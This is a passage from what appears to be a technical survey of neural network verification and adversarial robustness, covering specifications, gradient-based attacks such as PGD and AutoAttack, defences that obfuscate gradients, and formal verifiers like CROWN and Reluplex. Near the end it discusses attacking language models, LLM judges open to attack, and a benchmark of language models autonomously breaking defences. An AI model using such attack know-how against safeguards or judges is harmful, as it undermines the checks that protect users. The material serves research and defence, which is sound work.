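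Nobody can write a specification like property 3 for a network that takes camera images. *The CAISAR Platform* (2025) describes functional specifications for images and text as often impractical, if not impossible, and gives this as the reason research has stayed centred on local robustness. *Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) gives the example of requiring that a controller always predict a right turn if the image indicates one. As with the driving rule of Mozumder and colleagues, nobody can state the input condition in pixels. The paper replaces the condition on the image with a flat-sided region in the input space of a combined network. A verifier can work with this region, but somebody still has to show that it corresponds to the right images.

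### Properties that relate several inputs or networks

Some requirements can't be checked one input at a time. A bank may want its loan network to be monotonic in income, meaning that if two applicants differ only in income, the one who earns more must not get the worse decision. Showing a violation takes two runs of the network, one for each applicant. Seshia and colleagues class monotonicity as a hyperproperty, which is a property of sets of runs.

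The small network is monotonic in x2, since raising x2 can only raise h1 and lower h2. It is not monotonic in x1, since raising x1 from 0 to 0.2 while x2 stays at −0.5 lowers the output f from −0.5 to −0.7.

Global robustness also relates two inputs. Katz and colleagues require that if two inputs are within δ of each other, each output score differs by at most a set amount, which is 2δ for the small network. They compare scores rather than classes because any network with two classes has a boundary between them, and nearby inputs on either side of it get different classes. *Verifying Global Neural Network Specifications using Hyperproperties* (2023) gives a version in which the network has an extra class for marking inputs where it isn't robust.

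Fairness can be defined in several ways. Individual fairness requires similar outputs for similar people, which is close to robustness with a different measure of distance. Counterfactual fairness requires the decision to stay the same if a protected attribute, such as sex, had been different. *NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki et al., 2026) presents a tool that can prove both over continuous regions of inputs, and reports the share of inputs for which the proof succeeds. Its version of counterfactual fairness requires the prediction to stay the same when the protected attribute changes. A network could meet this requirement and still discriminate through a correlated attribute, such as occupation. Detecting this requires a causal model of what else would have been different. Demographic parity requires an outcome to be equally likely in each group. It concerns probabilities over a population, so it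 can't be checked by comparing two inputs.

Verification tools share a language for stating properties, VNN-LIB. Its first version allowed one network with one input and one output. To compare two runs, people had to merge two copies of a network into one file, which meant that they verified something other than the file they deployed. Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026), in *VNN-LIB 2.0*, remove this limit and give the language a precise grammar and meaning. After a line with the version number, a query about whether the small network is monotonic in x1 could look like this:

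```
(declare-network f
  (declare-input X real [2])
  (declare-output Y real [1]))
(declare-network g
  (equal-to f)
  (declare-input U real [2])
  (declare-output V real [1]))
(assert (<= X[0] U[0]))
(assert (== X[1] U[1]))
(assert (> Y[0] V[0]))
```

The query describes a violation, and the tool searches for inputs that make every assertion true. The pair of points above is a solution, which refutes the property. If there were no solution, the property would be proved. Numbering starts at 0, so X[0] is x1. The type "real" lets the tool ignore rounding errors. The line "equal-to" declares that f and g are the same network, so the tool can reuse results about one for the other. The line "isomorphic-to" is for networks with the same structure but different weights, such as a network before and after engineers retrain it or round its weights to save memory. Queries can also refer to hidden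 neurons.

Tools adopted the new version quickly, and every benchmark in the 2026 contest's main track had a VNN-LIB 2.0 version. Two new benchmarks, "isomorphic" and "monotonic", apply relational properties to ACAS Xu. On "isomorphic", the best tool proved 46 cases and refuted 4. On "monotonic", four tools refuted all 50. Ladner and colleagues had not yet received a description of either benchmark, so it is unclear whether the 50 failures are faults in the networks or whether good collision-avoidance advice is not monotonic.

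### The specification problem

Seshia and colleagues also think that perception tasks may be impossible to specify formally, and they suggest specifying the whole system instead. For emergency braking, the requirement is

G [vehicle moving ⇒ distance to obstacle > Δ]

where G means "at all times" and Δ is the minimum safe distance. The formula contains no pixels, and any engineer can judge whether it is sensible.

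Once the formula is written, someone still has to work out what the network must do to satisfy it. Seshia and colleagues can derive constraints on the network's inputs from the formula, but they describe these as guidance on where to look for counterexamples, not as a specification of the network. A proof also needs a model of the surroundings. A car that runs into the back of a moving vehicle violates the formula regardless of what the network detected, so engineers must state their assumptions about other drivers.

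Another approach is to learn specifications. *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) extracts input-output properties from the trained network. One could also train a second network to recognise a condition such as "the road bends right", and use its output as the specification's input condition. Safety requirements are scattered across regulations, incident reports, operating procedures and experts' knowledge, so *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes using large general-purpose models to draft candidate requirements, then validating them through consistency checks, evidence and human review.

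The main objection to a learned specification is that it inherits the errors of whatever it was learned from. For example, a tool that inferred properties from the small network could correctly report that the network outputs B whenever x1 is positive and x2 is negative. The network satisfies that property even at (0.5, −0.04), where the oracle requires A. Learning from data instead of the network helps only as far as the data are independent of the training set. If neither contains rain, the specification won't cover rain.

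Engineers can still use learned specifications to find behaviour they didn't expect and to check whether retraining has changed the network's behaviour. But an inferred property becomes evidence of safety only once someone with separate knowledge of the task has approved it. Consistency checks can't replace this approval, because a set of requirements can be consistent and still be wrong.

People also make mistakes in specifications. Huang and colleagues correctly define local robustness in words: the network gives every input in the region the same class. But their formula reverses the order of the quantifiers, so it requires only that each input have some class with the highest score, which is true of every network. The small network isn't robust at radius 0.55, yet it satisfies the formula as printed. Testing a specification on a network that should fail it is an easy way to catch such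 mistakes.

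## Adversarial attack and defence: measuring robustness by trying to break it

An adversarial attack searches the perturbation ball around a correctly classified input for a point that the network gets wrong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, write the search as an optimisation problem:

maximise L(z, c) over all valid inputs z within distance ε of x

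Here x is the original input, c is its correct class and L is the loss. A picture is "valid" if every pixel value lies between 0 and 1.

An attack that succeeds at distance d puts an upper bound of d on the safe radius, but a failed attack never proves that the ball is safe. Robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a network still gets right under the strongest attack tried, is likewise an upper bound on the true share. (Certified accuracy gives a lower bound.)

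Most published figures are for a white-box attacker, who knows every weight in the network. A black-box attacker can only submit inputs and look at the outputs.

### Following the gradient

A white-box attacker can use backpropagation, the algorithm that trains networks, to calculate how a small change in each input coordinate would affect the loss. These slopes form the gradient. The fast gradient sign method, from *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, takes a single step:

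z = x + ε · sign(gradient of L at x)

Every pixel moves by the full ε, up if the loss gradient for that pixel is positive and down if it is negative. If the loss were a linear function of the input, this step would maximise the loss within the ball. The loss of a real network is nonlinear, so the gradient at x can be inaccurate by the end of the step.

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps of size α and recalculates the gradient after each one. If a step leaves the ball, the attack clips each coordinate back to within ε of its original value. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) describes PGD as starting from a random point in the ball. Attackers usually run it several times from different starting points and keep the best result, because a single run can get stuck.

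### A failed attack on the small network

The small network shows how that happens. The attacker wants an answer of B within 0.55 of (0.5, 0.5), and therefore tries to make f negative. The ReLU has a corner at 0, where its slope is undefined, and we follow the usual software convention of setting the slope there to 0. With steps of 0.11, two runs of PGD go as follows:

| Step | Start at (0.5, 0.5) | f | Start at (0.6, 0.4) | f |
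|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 | (0.6, 0.4) | 0.8 |
| 1 | (0.39, 0.39) | 0.78 | (0.6, 0.29) | 0.58 |
| 2 | (0.28, 0.28) | 0.56 | (0.6, 0.18) | 0.36 |
| 3 | (0.17, 0.17) | 0.34 | (0.6, 0.07) | 0.14 |
| 4 | (0.06, 0.06) | 0.12 | (0.6, −0.04) | −0.08 |
| 5 | (−0.05, −0.05) | 0 | (0.6, −0.05) | −0.1 |

At (0.5, 0.5), x1 − x2 is 0, so the second neuron contributes no slope and the attack follows only the gradient of the first. It lowers both inputs equally to reduce x1 + x2, which keeps x1 − x2 at 0. The run ends at (−0.05, −0.05), where both neurons output zero, f = 0 and the class is still A. The gradient there is also zero, so further steps change nothing.

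At (0.6, 0.4) both neurons are active and f = 2·x2. The attack lowers only x2 and finds an adversarial example on the fourth step.

Someone who ran only the first attack could report that the network withstood PGD at ε = 0.55, although its safe radius is 0.5. Random restarts would help where more steps would not, because every start with x1 greater than x2 succeeds and every other start gets stuck. The successful starts fill half the square, so ten random starts would all fail only about once in a thousand tries.

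### Why AutoAttack combines four attacks

Croce and Hein found two common reasons why PGD fails on real networks. One is the fixed step size, which affects the result a lot and has no single best value. The other is the usual loss, cross-entropy. When the network assigns the right class a probability close to 1, the gradient of this loss is close to zero, and the computer may round it to exactly zero.

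A network can cause this without being any more robust. Multiplying both scores of the small network by 1,000 doesn't change the class it predicts at any input. But at (0.6, 0.4) the probability of B becomes about e^(−800), which is too small for standard 64-bit arithmetic to store, so the computed gradient is zero and the attack that succeeded above fails.

Croce and Hein's AutoAttack runs four attacks, and an input counts as robust only if all of them fail:

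- **APGD with cross-entropy.** This version of PGD starts with a step of 2ε. At set checkpoints it halves the step if fewer than 75% of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, and then resumes from the best point so far.
- **APGD with a loss based on ratios of score differences.** Multiplying all the scores by 1,000 leaves this loss unchanged. The attack aims at nine wrong classes in turn.
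- **FAB.** This attack looks for the smallest change that alters the class.
- **Square Attack.** This is a random search that uses only the network's outputs, so a missing gradient doesn't affect it.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. In all but two cases, robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10%. They recommend AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and don't regard it as the strongest possible attack.

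### Adversarial training

The most successful defence is to train on the attacks themselves. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimise the average loss on the training examples. Adversarial training minimises the average of the worst loss in each ball:

minimise over θ: average over (x, y) of [ maximum over |δ| ≤ ε of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

The inner maximisation attacks the current network, and the outer minimisation adjusts the weights so that the network gets the attacked inputs right. In practice, each round of training runs a few steps of PGD on a batch of images and updates the weights on the results. With ten attack steps per image, a common choice, a round takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one, according to *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024).

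Training the small network with the successful attack would use the point (0.6, −0.05), where both hidden neurons are active. The gradient there would, among other changes, raise the bias of the first neuron. A bias of 0.1 would by itself make the class A throughout the ball of radius 0.55, because the first sum becomes x1 + x2 + 0.1, which is at least x1 − x2 whenever x2 is at least −0.05.

Training with the failed attack would use the input (−0.05, −0.05), where both hidden neurons output zero. No gradient reaches their weights, so training on this input doesn't change them. Tramèr and colleagues found a similar problem in published work. Several teams had combined adversarial training with a defence that disabled their own training attack, and their models were less robust than with adversarial training alone.

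### The record of broken defences

Many early defences looked robust for the same reason that the small network did. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from papers accepted that year at ICLR, a machine learning conference. The papers claimed, without proof, that these defences withstood white-box attacks. Seven of the nine relied on gradients that were missing, random or numerically useless.

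Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly, within the limits each paper had set on the attacker. Some of these defences cleaned up the image with a step that has no usable gradient. Since the cleaned image closely resembles the original, the attackers ran the cleaning step as normal but calculated the gradient as if it did nothing. Against defences that added randomness, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. Accuracy under attack fell to between 0% and 9% for the six, and to 55% for the seventh.

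The other two defences were forms of adversarial training. The version by Madry and colleagues kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 0.031 (about 8/255), and the attacks didn't contradict its original claims. The other kept 15% with changes of up to about half that size.

Athalye and colleagues also listed signs that a defence is hiding its gradients:

1. One-step attacks do better than iterative ones.
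2. Black-box attacks do better than white-box ones.
3. Attacks with no limit on the perturbation still fail on some inputs.
4. Random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss.
5. Raising ε doesn't raise the success rate.

The failed attack on the small network would have triggered several of these. It fails from (0.5, 0.5) at every ε. About 4.4% of the ball of radius 0.55 is class B, so a hundred random points from the ball would include an adversarial example 99% of the time. But a defence can pass all five checks and still hide its gradients, as Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. They wrote the paper because researchers had begun to treat the list as conclusive.

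By 2020 nearly all new defences came with tests against adaptive attacks, which are designed for the specific defence being tested. Tramèr and colleagues picked thirteen defences from leading conferences and broke them all. They used only known techniques, and their attacks were simpler than those in the original papers. The developers of twelve defences agreed that the attacks worked, and the remaining team didn't reply.

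One of the thirteen, k-Winners-Take-All, replaces the ReLU with a rule that keeps only the largest outputs in each layer and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the input can alter which outputs are kept, so the loss jumps and its gradient is accurate only very close to the point where it is computed. Combined with adversarial training, the defence reportedly achieved 50.0% accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10. Tramèr and colleagues attacked it using the gradient averaged over 20,000 random points near the image, which smooths out the jumps, and accuracy fell to 0.16%.

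These two studies don't show how often defences fail in general, because Tramèr and colleagues chose the defences they studied to illustrate different ideas. Still, a robust accuracy measured only by the defence's developers deserves little confidence.

Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have broken all thirteen defences. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models, nevertheless ranks models mainly by a standard test, AutoAttack, and uses adaptive attacks as a supplement. Its maintainers believe that a standard test is accurate in most cases if they restrict which kinds of model may enter. This seems reasonable for an ordinary network with adversarially trained weights, but much less so for one with an unusual component. Automation may also improve. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025)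 is a benchmark that measures whether language models can break published defences on their own.

### The current records, and what they cost

No model on RobustBench is newer than 2024, according to Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, who compared the leaderboard with ordinary image classifiers in July 2026. The same method holds all three of these records:

| Dataset | ε | Best robust accuracy | Same model, no attack | Best ordinary model, no attack |
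|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 75.28% | 93.6% | 99.5% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 44.78% | 75.13% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 62.12% | 78.80% | 91.0% |

*MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) takes a network that has finished adversarial training and adds an operator before each activation function. The operator replaces any value close to its training-set average with that average. This is meant to block small variations that carry little information but that an attacker could exploit. On CIFAR-10, it raised the record from 73.71% to 75.28%.

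There is reason to be cautious about that gain, because the operator is flat near the average and its gradient there is zero. Amini and colleagues add it only after training for this reason. Several of the broken defences worked in the same way, by leaving attacks without a useful gradient. Square Attack needs no gradient, so it provides some protection against a false result, but the earlier 73.71% is probably the safer figure.

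The ImageNet record may also understate what is possible. *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports 71.54% accuracy under AutoAttack, using synthetic images and larger models. This figure is comparable to the record only if both attacks used the same ε.

To reach 73.71%, Bartoldson and colleagues used 500 million training samples, with seven pictures from a generative model for every real one. CIFAR-10 itself has 50,000 training pictures. Training took more than 10^21 arithmetic operations.

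They chose the sizes of the network and the training set with the help of scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to many smaller training runs. For perfect synthetic data, one of these has the form

loss = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of weights, D is the number of training samples and E is the loss that would remain however large both became. The other letters are constants estimated from the runs. According to the fit, N and D should grow at about the same rate. The previous record holder had too large a network for its training budget, and a network less than a third of the size beat it by about one percentage point with the same amount of computing.

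The same laws predict that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 will level off at about 90%, even with unlimited data and computing power. Getting close to that level would take about 10^30 operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest graphics processors of 2024. This estimate is very rough because it extrapolates about nine orders of magnitude beyond the largest run. It also assumes current training methods and architectures, and a better method could change the curve. Still, the prediction is decent evidence that more computing power alone won't solve the problem.

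Bartoldson and colleagues then checked whether the network's errors explained the missing 10%. They showed the 2,629 attacked test pictures that their best network misclassified to three members of the research team and to the language model GPT-4. By their criteria, 727 of the pictures no longer showed the labelled object clearly. Some were ambiguous, and others looked enough like a different class that most of the people made the same mistake as the network.

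If people classified all the other pictures correctly, their average accuracy on the attacked test set would be about 90%, close to the predicted ceiling. Excluding the 727 pictures raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%. Three researchers' judgements of tiny pictures are a weak basis for a precise figure, but the example pictures show that a change of 8/255 sometimes changes the correct answer, so that the altered picture isn't an adversarial example.

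### Why adversarial examples exist

Researchers still don't agree on what causes adversarial examples. Szegedy and colleagues thought of them as small, scattered pockets in the input space. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* proposed instead that they arise because networks behave too much like linear functions in a high-dimensional space.

To illustrate this second view, suppose a score is a weighted sum of the 3,072 numbers in a CIFAR-10 picture, and every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who changes each number by 8/255 in the direction of its weight's sign moves the score by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255, or about 0.96, even though each change is invisible. If the directions are random, most of the changes cancel and the score typically moves by only about 0.017. This explains why random noise does so little harm, and why one gradient step is often enough to fool an undefended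 network.

It doesn't explain why training produces such weights. One answer is that the data contain patterns that predict the label but that a small change to the input can reverse, and that training only for accuracy does not discourage a network from using them. Experiments that separate these fragile patterns from robust ones support this view. The title of *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* suggests a more pessimistic answer, that such networks are normally vulnerable whatever the data.

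These accounts are partly compatible. Fragile patterns could determine the direction of the weights, while the number of dimensions determines how much damage a small change does. The pocket account fits less well with the success of such simple attacks, because a single straight step would be unlikely to land in a small, scattered pocket.

### Does robustness cost accuracy?

Robust models are less accurate on ordinary pictures, as the table of records shows, but part of that gap comes from comparing different architectures. When Bunzel matched each robust model with an ordinary network of the same or a similar architecture, the average gap was 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 8.5 points on ImageNet. About half the matches across the four benchmarks were only approximate. Only two robust models beat their ordinary counterparts, each by about 0.4 points.

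Tsipras and colleagues (2019) argued, roughly as follows, that the trade-off between accuracy and robustness is inherent. Suppose one feature of the input gives the right class 95% of the time, and an attacker can't change it. Another 400 features are each weakly related to the class, with an average of 0.2 for one class and −0.2 for the other, and a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that averages these 400 features is right more than 99.9% of the time, but an attacker who can shift each one by 0.4 makes it almost always wrong. A classifier that uses only the first feature is right 95% of the time with or without the attack. No amount of training can produce a classifier that is more than 99.9% accurate without the attack and still 95% accurate under it.

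That proves that a trade-off can exist, but not that photographs have this structure. People recognise objects accurately and are hard to fool with small changes, which suggests that pictures contain enough robust information for a better classifier. Pang and colleagues (2022) argued that accuracy and robustness could be compatible if robustness is suitably defined. The invalid pictures that Bartoldson and colleagues found lend this some support, because a benchmark creates an artificial conflict when it counts the old label as correct for a picture of something else.

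The repaired small network is another example of how the conflict can arise. Raising the bias to 0.1 makes the network classify every input with x2 at least −0.05 as A. This includes (2, −0.03), which is far outside the ball and used to be classified as B. If B was correct, the repair improved robustness near one input but introduced an error at another. A more flexible network could change its classification only inside the ball.

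Current methods for making models robust clearly reduce accuracy on unattacked pictures, but there is no good evidence that this loss is unavoidable. The loss has also shrunk. The average accuracy of robust ImageNet models on unattacked pictures rose from 63% for those published in 2019 to 77% for those published in 2024, while the best ordinary model improved from 88% to 91%.

### Are small perturbations the right problem?

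An attacker rarely needs to keep a change invisible. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign. In his talk *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who helped break many of the defences above, says the standard attack is "not a real threat". He still considers it important because it shows how easily machine learning models can be made to fail in settings that do matter.

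The usual argument for using a small ball is that robustness inside it is necessary, though not sufficient, for real security. A system that fails when pixels change by 8/255 will presumably also fail against an attacker with more freedom. This is mostly right, except for invalid pictures, where the object itself has changed and the network should not keep its answer.

RobustBench also points to other uses of robust networks, including transfer to new tasks, interpretability and resistance to kinds of change not seen in training. But Athalye and colleagues note that training against L∞ attacks gives only limited protection when the attacker measures distance in another way. A high leaderboard score is therefore weak evidence that a network will cope with changes such as rain, rotation or an added sticker.

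The best argument for restricting attacks to a small ball around each image may be that it makes failure easy to measure. Everyone attacks the same images within the same limits, and any misclassification counts as a failure. This allowed researchers to discover that most early defences didn't work, and to confirm that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from about 47% in 2018 to over 70%.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that the field is losing this advantage as it moves to language models. An attacker may enter any text, so there is no bounded set of changes to an input to search. Gradients are much less useful for choosing words than for adjusting pixels, and people still found better attacks than algorithms did. "Harmful output" has no formal definition, so researchers often ask another language model to judge whether an attack succeeded, and that model can be wrong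 or open to attack itself. Companies also change their systems without notice, which makes results hard to reproduce. Rando and colleagues warn that another decade of work could produce little meaningful progress.

Rando and colleagues consider the reply that the problems only look harder because researchers have moved from toy problems to real security. This is partly right, since an unbounded attacker was always the realistic case, and researchers could have made image robustness just as intractable by dropping the limit on ε. Rando and colleagues also accept that newer models may be harder to attack on average, but they object that this is little evidence about the worst case. The history of image defences supports them. Thirteen teams tested their own defences against a precisely defined attacker, most of them with adaptive attacks, and all thirteen overestimated how robust their defences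 were. Teams are unlikely to do better with a vaguer target and weaker automatic attacks. Rando and colleagues suggest that researchers state in each paper whether they aim to expose a real vulnerability or to advance scientific understanding, and that those with the second aim stick to small, formally defined problems.

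## Verification: proving that a property holds

Attacks can only put an upper bound on the safe radius, so the lower bound has to come from a verifier. A verifier covers every input in the ball at once, usually by calculating bounds on the network's values. For the small network, it has to prove that f is at least 0 throughout the ball.

### Sound, complete, and what a guarantee is worth

A verifier is sound if it never reports that a property holds when it does not. It is complete if, given enough time, it settles every case. Either is trivial to achieve alone, since a program that always prints "unknown" is sound and one that always prints "proved" is complete.

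Huang and colleagues distinguish several kinds of guarantee. An exact (deterministic) guarantee requires a method that is both sound and complete, while a one-sided guarantee requires only soundness. A method with converging bounds can get an upper bound on the minimum of f by running the network on any input in the ball. At ε = 0.4, the reference input shows that the minimum is at most 1, and the corner (0.1, 0.1) lowers this bound to 0.2. Once the method has also proved that f is at least 0.2 throughout the ball, the two bounds are equal and the minimum is 0.2.

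Unlike those three kinds of guarantee, a statistical guarantee doesn't rest on a mathematical proof about the whole ball. Suppose the small network classifies 300 random points from a ball, all as A. We can then claim with 95% confidence that class B fills less than 1% of the ball. At ε = 0.51 this claim is true, since B fills about 0.98%, but the network isn't robust there. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) describes an option of this kind in NNV, a tool from Vanderbilt University. It uses conformal prediction, which runs the network on a sample of inputs and derives a range that should contain a new output with a stated probability. This scales to larger networks than NNV's other methods.

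### Interval bounds

The simplest sound method pushes ranges through the network's arithmetic. With ε = 0.3, both inputs run from 0.2 to 0.8, and so:

- x1 + x2 runs from 0.4 to 1.6, and h1 has the same range.
- x1 − x2 runs from −0.6 to 0.6, so h2 runs from 0 to 0.6.
- f = h1 − h2 is at least 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2.

The lower bound is negative, so the calculation gives no verdict, although the true minimum of f in this ball is 0.4. The bound is loose because the calculation ignores that both neurons take the same inputs. Within the ball, x1 + x2 reaches its worst case of 0.4 only at (0.2, 0.2), and x1 − x2 reaches its worst case of 0.6 only at (0.8, 0.2), so no single input produces both.

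Interval bounds take little more computation than running the network a couple of times. But in a deep network, each layer starts from ranges that are already too wide, and the excess usually grows from layer to layer.

### Linear relaxation

A better method keeps track of how each neuron depends on the inputs. This is easy for a ReLU whose weighted sum z keeps the same sign throughout the ball, because its output is then exactly z or exactly 0. Verifiers call such a neuron stable. The difficulty comes from unstable neurons, where z lies between a lower limit l below 0 and an upper limit u above 0. The graph of max(0, z) has a corner in that range, but it never rises above the straight line that joins its two ends:

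h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

The line αz is a lower bound on h for any α between 0 and 1. These two lines replace the corner with bounds that are linear in z.

At ε = 0.3 the first neuron of the small network is stable, so h1 = x1 + x2. The second has l = −0.6 and u = 0.6, so the upper line is

h2 ≤ 0.6(x1 − x2 + 0.6)/1.2 = 0.5·(x1 − x2) + 0.3

Since f subtracts h2, an upper limit on h2 gives a lower limit on f:

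f ≥ (x1 + x2) − 0.5·(x1 − x2) − 0.3 = 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.3

This is smallest when both inputs are 0.2, where it equals 0.1. The class is therefore A everywhere within 0.3 of the reference input.

CROWN, a widely used method of this kind, does the same for deep networks by working backwards. It starts with the output as a weighted sum of the neurons in the last hidden layer. It replaces each neuron with its lower line if the coefficient is positive and its upper line if the coefficient is negative. This gives a weighted sum of the layer before, and CROWN repeats the step until only the inputs remain. It then finds the minimum over the ball by setting each input to whichever end of its range lowers the sum. The lines depend on l and u, so CROWN first has to run the same procedure to find them for the neurons of every earlier hidden layer.

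The method fails at ε = 0.4. The second neuron now has l = −0.8 and u = 0.8, and the limit becomes 0.5·x1 + 1.5·x2 − 0.4, which is −0.2 when both inputs are 0.1. At that corner x1 − x2 is 0, so h2 is 0, but the upper line allows values up to 0.4.

### Zonotopes and other abstract domains

Another family of methods comes from abstract interpretation, a technique for analysing ordinary programs. These methods replace the set of values that a layer can take with a simpler shape that contains the set, and apply a rule for how each operation changes the shape. The type of shape, such as the boxes used by interval bounds, is called the abstract domain.

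A zonotope is a shape built by adding line segments to a centre point. In practice, a verifier writes each value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns that lie between −1 and 1. At ε = 0.3, the inputs are x1 = 0.5 + 0.3·e1 and x2 = 0.5 + 0.3·e2. Sums are exact and keep the connections between neurons:

x1 + x2 = 1 + 0.3·e1 + 0.3·e2

x1 − x2 = 0.3·e1 − 0.3·e2

The ReLU of the second neuron isn't linear, so the verifier encloses it between two parallel lines, 0.5z and 0.5z + 0.3, and adds a new unknown e3 for the position between them. This gives

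h2 = 0.15 + 0.15·e1 − 0.15·e2 + 0.15·e3

f = 0.85 + 0.15·e1 + 0.45·e2 − 0.15·e3

Setting the unknowns to their worst values gives f ≥ 0.85 − 0.75 = 0.1, the same bound as linear relaxation. The two methods agree here because they use the same upper line. They can differ when a lower line matters, because the zonotope's lines must be parallel, whereas CROWN can choose the lower slope freely.

CORA and PyRAT, two of the tools that Kaulen and colleagues describe, are built on zonotopes. NNV and nnenum use star sets, which also allow linear constraints on the unknowns. These constraints let a tool cut a set where a ReLU switches on and follow both pieces exactly.

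### Exact encodings

Exact methods keep the corner of the ReLU instead of smoothing it over. One way is to hand the whole network to a solver for mixed-integer programs, which are optimisation problems with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For one ReLU with l ≤ z ≤ u, the encoding uses a variable a that must be 0 or 1:

- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u·a
- h ≤ z − l·(1 − a)

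If a = 1, the last constraint becomes h ≤ z, which together with h ≥ z forces h = z. If a = 0, the third constraint becomes h ≤ 0, which together with h ≥ 0 forces h = 0. The solver minimises f subject to these constraints for every unstable neuron, and the answer is the exact minimum.

This encoding is closely related to linear relaxation. If a may take any value between 0 and 1, the third constraint requires a to be at least h/u, and substituting this into the fourth gives h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l), which is the upper line again. Mixed-integer solvers normally begin by relaxing the whole-number variables in this way, so at ε = 0.4 they would start from the same −0.2 that linear relaxation gives. They would then try a = 0 and a = 1 separately.

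The other exact approach comes from solvers for logical formulas with arithmetic. Reluplex, the verifier by Katz and colleagues, represents each ReLU's z and h as separate variables that are at first unrelated. It uses an extension of the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs, to look for values that satisfy the linear constraints and violate the property. If some h differs from max(0, z), it repairs that pair and continues. If the same pair repeatedly needs repair, it splits the problem into two cases, one with the neuron on and one with it off.

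For the small network at ε = 0.4, Reluplex would look for a point with f below 0. It might begin with x1 = x2 = 0.5, h1 = 1 and h2 = 1.1, where f = −0.1. But z is 0 for the second neuron, so h2 should be 0, and setting it to 0 makes f positive. Raising z to 1.1 doesn't work either, because z can't exceed 0.8. Reluplex can then split the second neuron into two cases. A negative f requires 2·x2 < 0 in the "on" case and x1 + x2 < 0 in the "off" case. Neither is possible when both inputs are at least 0.1, so the property holds.

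Postponing splits matters because n unstable neurons can produce up to 2^n cases. Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, takes the same approach but also supports other piecewise-linear activation functions and can divide the cases among several processors. NeuralSAT uses conflict-driven clause learning, another technique from logic solvers. When a combination of "on" and "off" neurons leads to a contradiction, the tool records the combination and never explores it again.

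### Branch and bound

The exact methods share a structure called branch and bound. A verifier computes a lower bound on f. If the bound is at least 0, the property holds. Otherwise, the verifier searches for a counterexample and, if it finds none, splits the problem into parts and bounds each part separately. Mixed-integer solvers, Reluplex and most modern verifiers work this way, differing mainly in how they compute the bounds and what they split.

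At ε = 0.4, splitting on the sign of x1 − x2 settles the question immediately:

- If x1 − x2 is at least 0, then h2 = x1 − x2 and f = 2·x2, which is at least 0.2.
- If x1 − x2 is at most 0, then h2 = 0 and f = x1 + x2, which is also at least 0.2.

The methods can be compared at every radius up to 0.5, because the first neuron is never off in those balls:

| Method | Lower limit on f | ε = 0.3 | ε = 0.4 | Largest radius proved |
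|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bounds | 1 − 4ε | −0.2 | −0.6 | 0.25 |
| Linear relaxation or zonotope | 1 − 3ε | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.33 |
| Linear relaxation with one split | 1 − 2ε | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

A verifier can also split the inputs. Cutting the ε = 0.4 ball at x1 = 0.5 and applying linear relaxation to each half gives about 0.07 on the right but −0.07 on the left. Cutting the left half again at x2 = 0.5 gives 0 and 0.6, which completes the proof with three boxes. Splitting on the neuron took less work here, but splitting on inputs can take less for a network with few inputs and many neurons. PyRAT splits on inputs for smaller problems and on neurons for larger ReLU networks.

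Splitting on neurons is complete because there are finitely many of them, and once each has a fixed state, the network is linear and a linear program gives the exact minimum. Splitting on inputs isn't quite complete. At ε = 0.5, the minimum of f is exactly 0, at points that include the corner (0, 0). A square of side δ touching that corner always gets a lower bound of −δ/2, so the verifier can keep splitting forever without reaching a verdict.

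Bounding takes less computation than splitting, so tools usually try the less demanding steps first. NNV starts by running the network on a fixed number of samples to look for a counterexample. If it finds none, it tries a rough enclosure, then a tighter one, and uses exact analysis only if both fail.

### How α,β-CROWN uses graphics processors

α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 verification contest, combines most of these ideas. According to its developers' description, reproduced by Ladner and colleagues, its core is the backward calculation of CROWN. This calculation consists almost entirely of matrix multiplications, the operations that graphics processors do fastest. A verifier can therefore bound many subproblems in one batch, which is much harder with a conventional linear-programming solver.

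The α in the name is the slope of the lower line, h ≥ αz. Every slope between 0 and 1 is sound, so the tool can search for the best one without risking a false proof. At ε = 0.55 both neurons of the small network are unstable, and the limit is

f ≥ α·(x1 + x2) − 0.5·(x1 − x2) − 0.55

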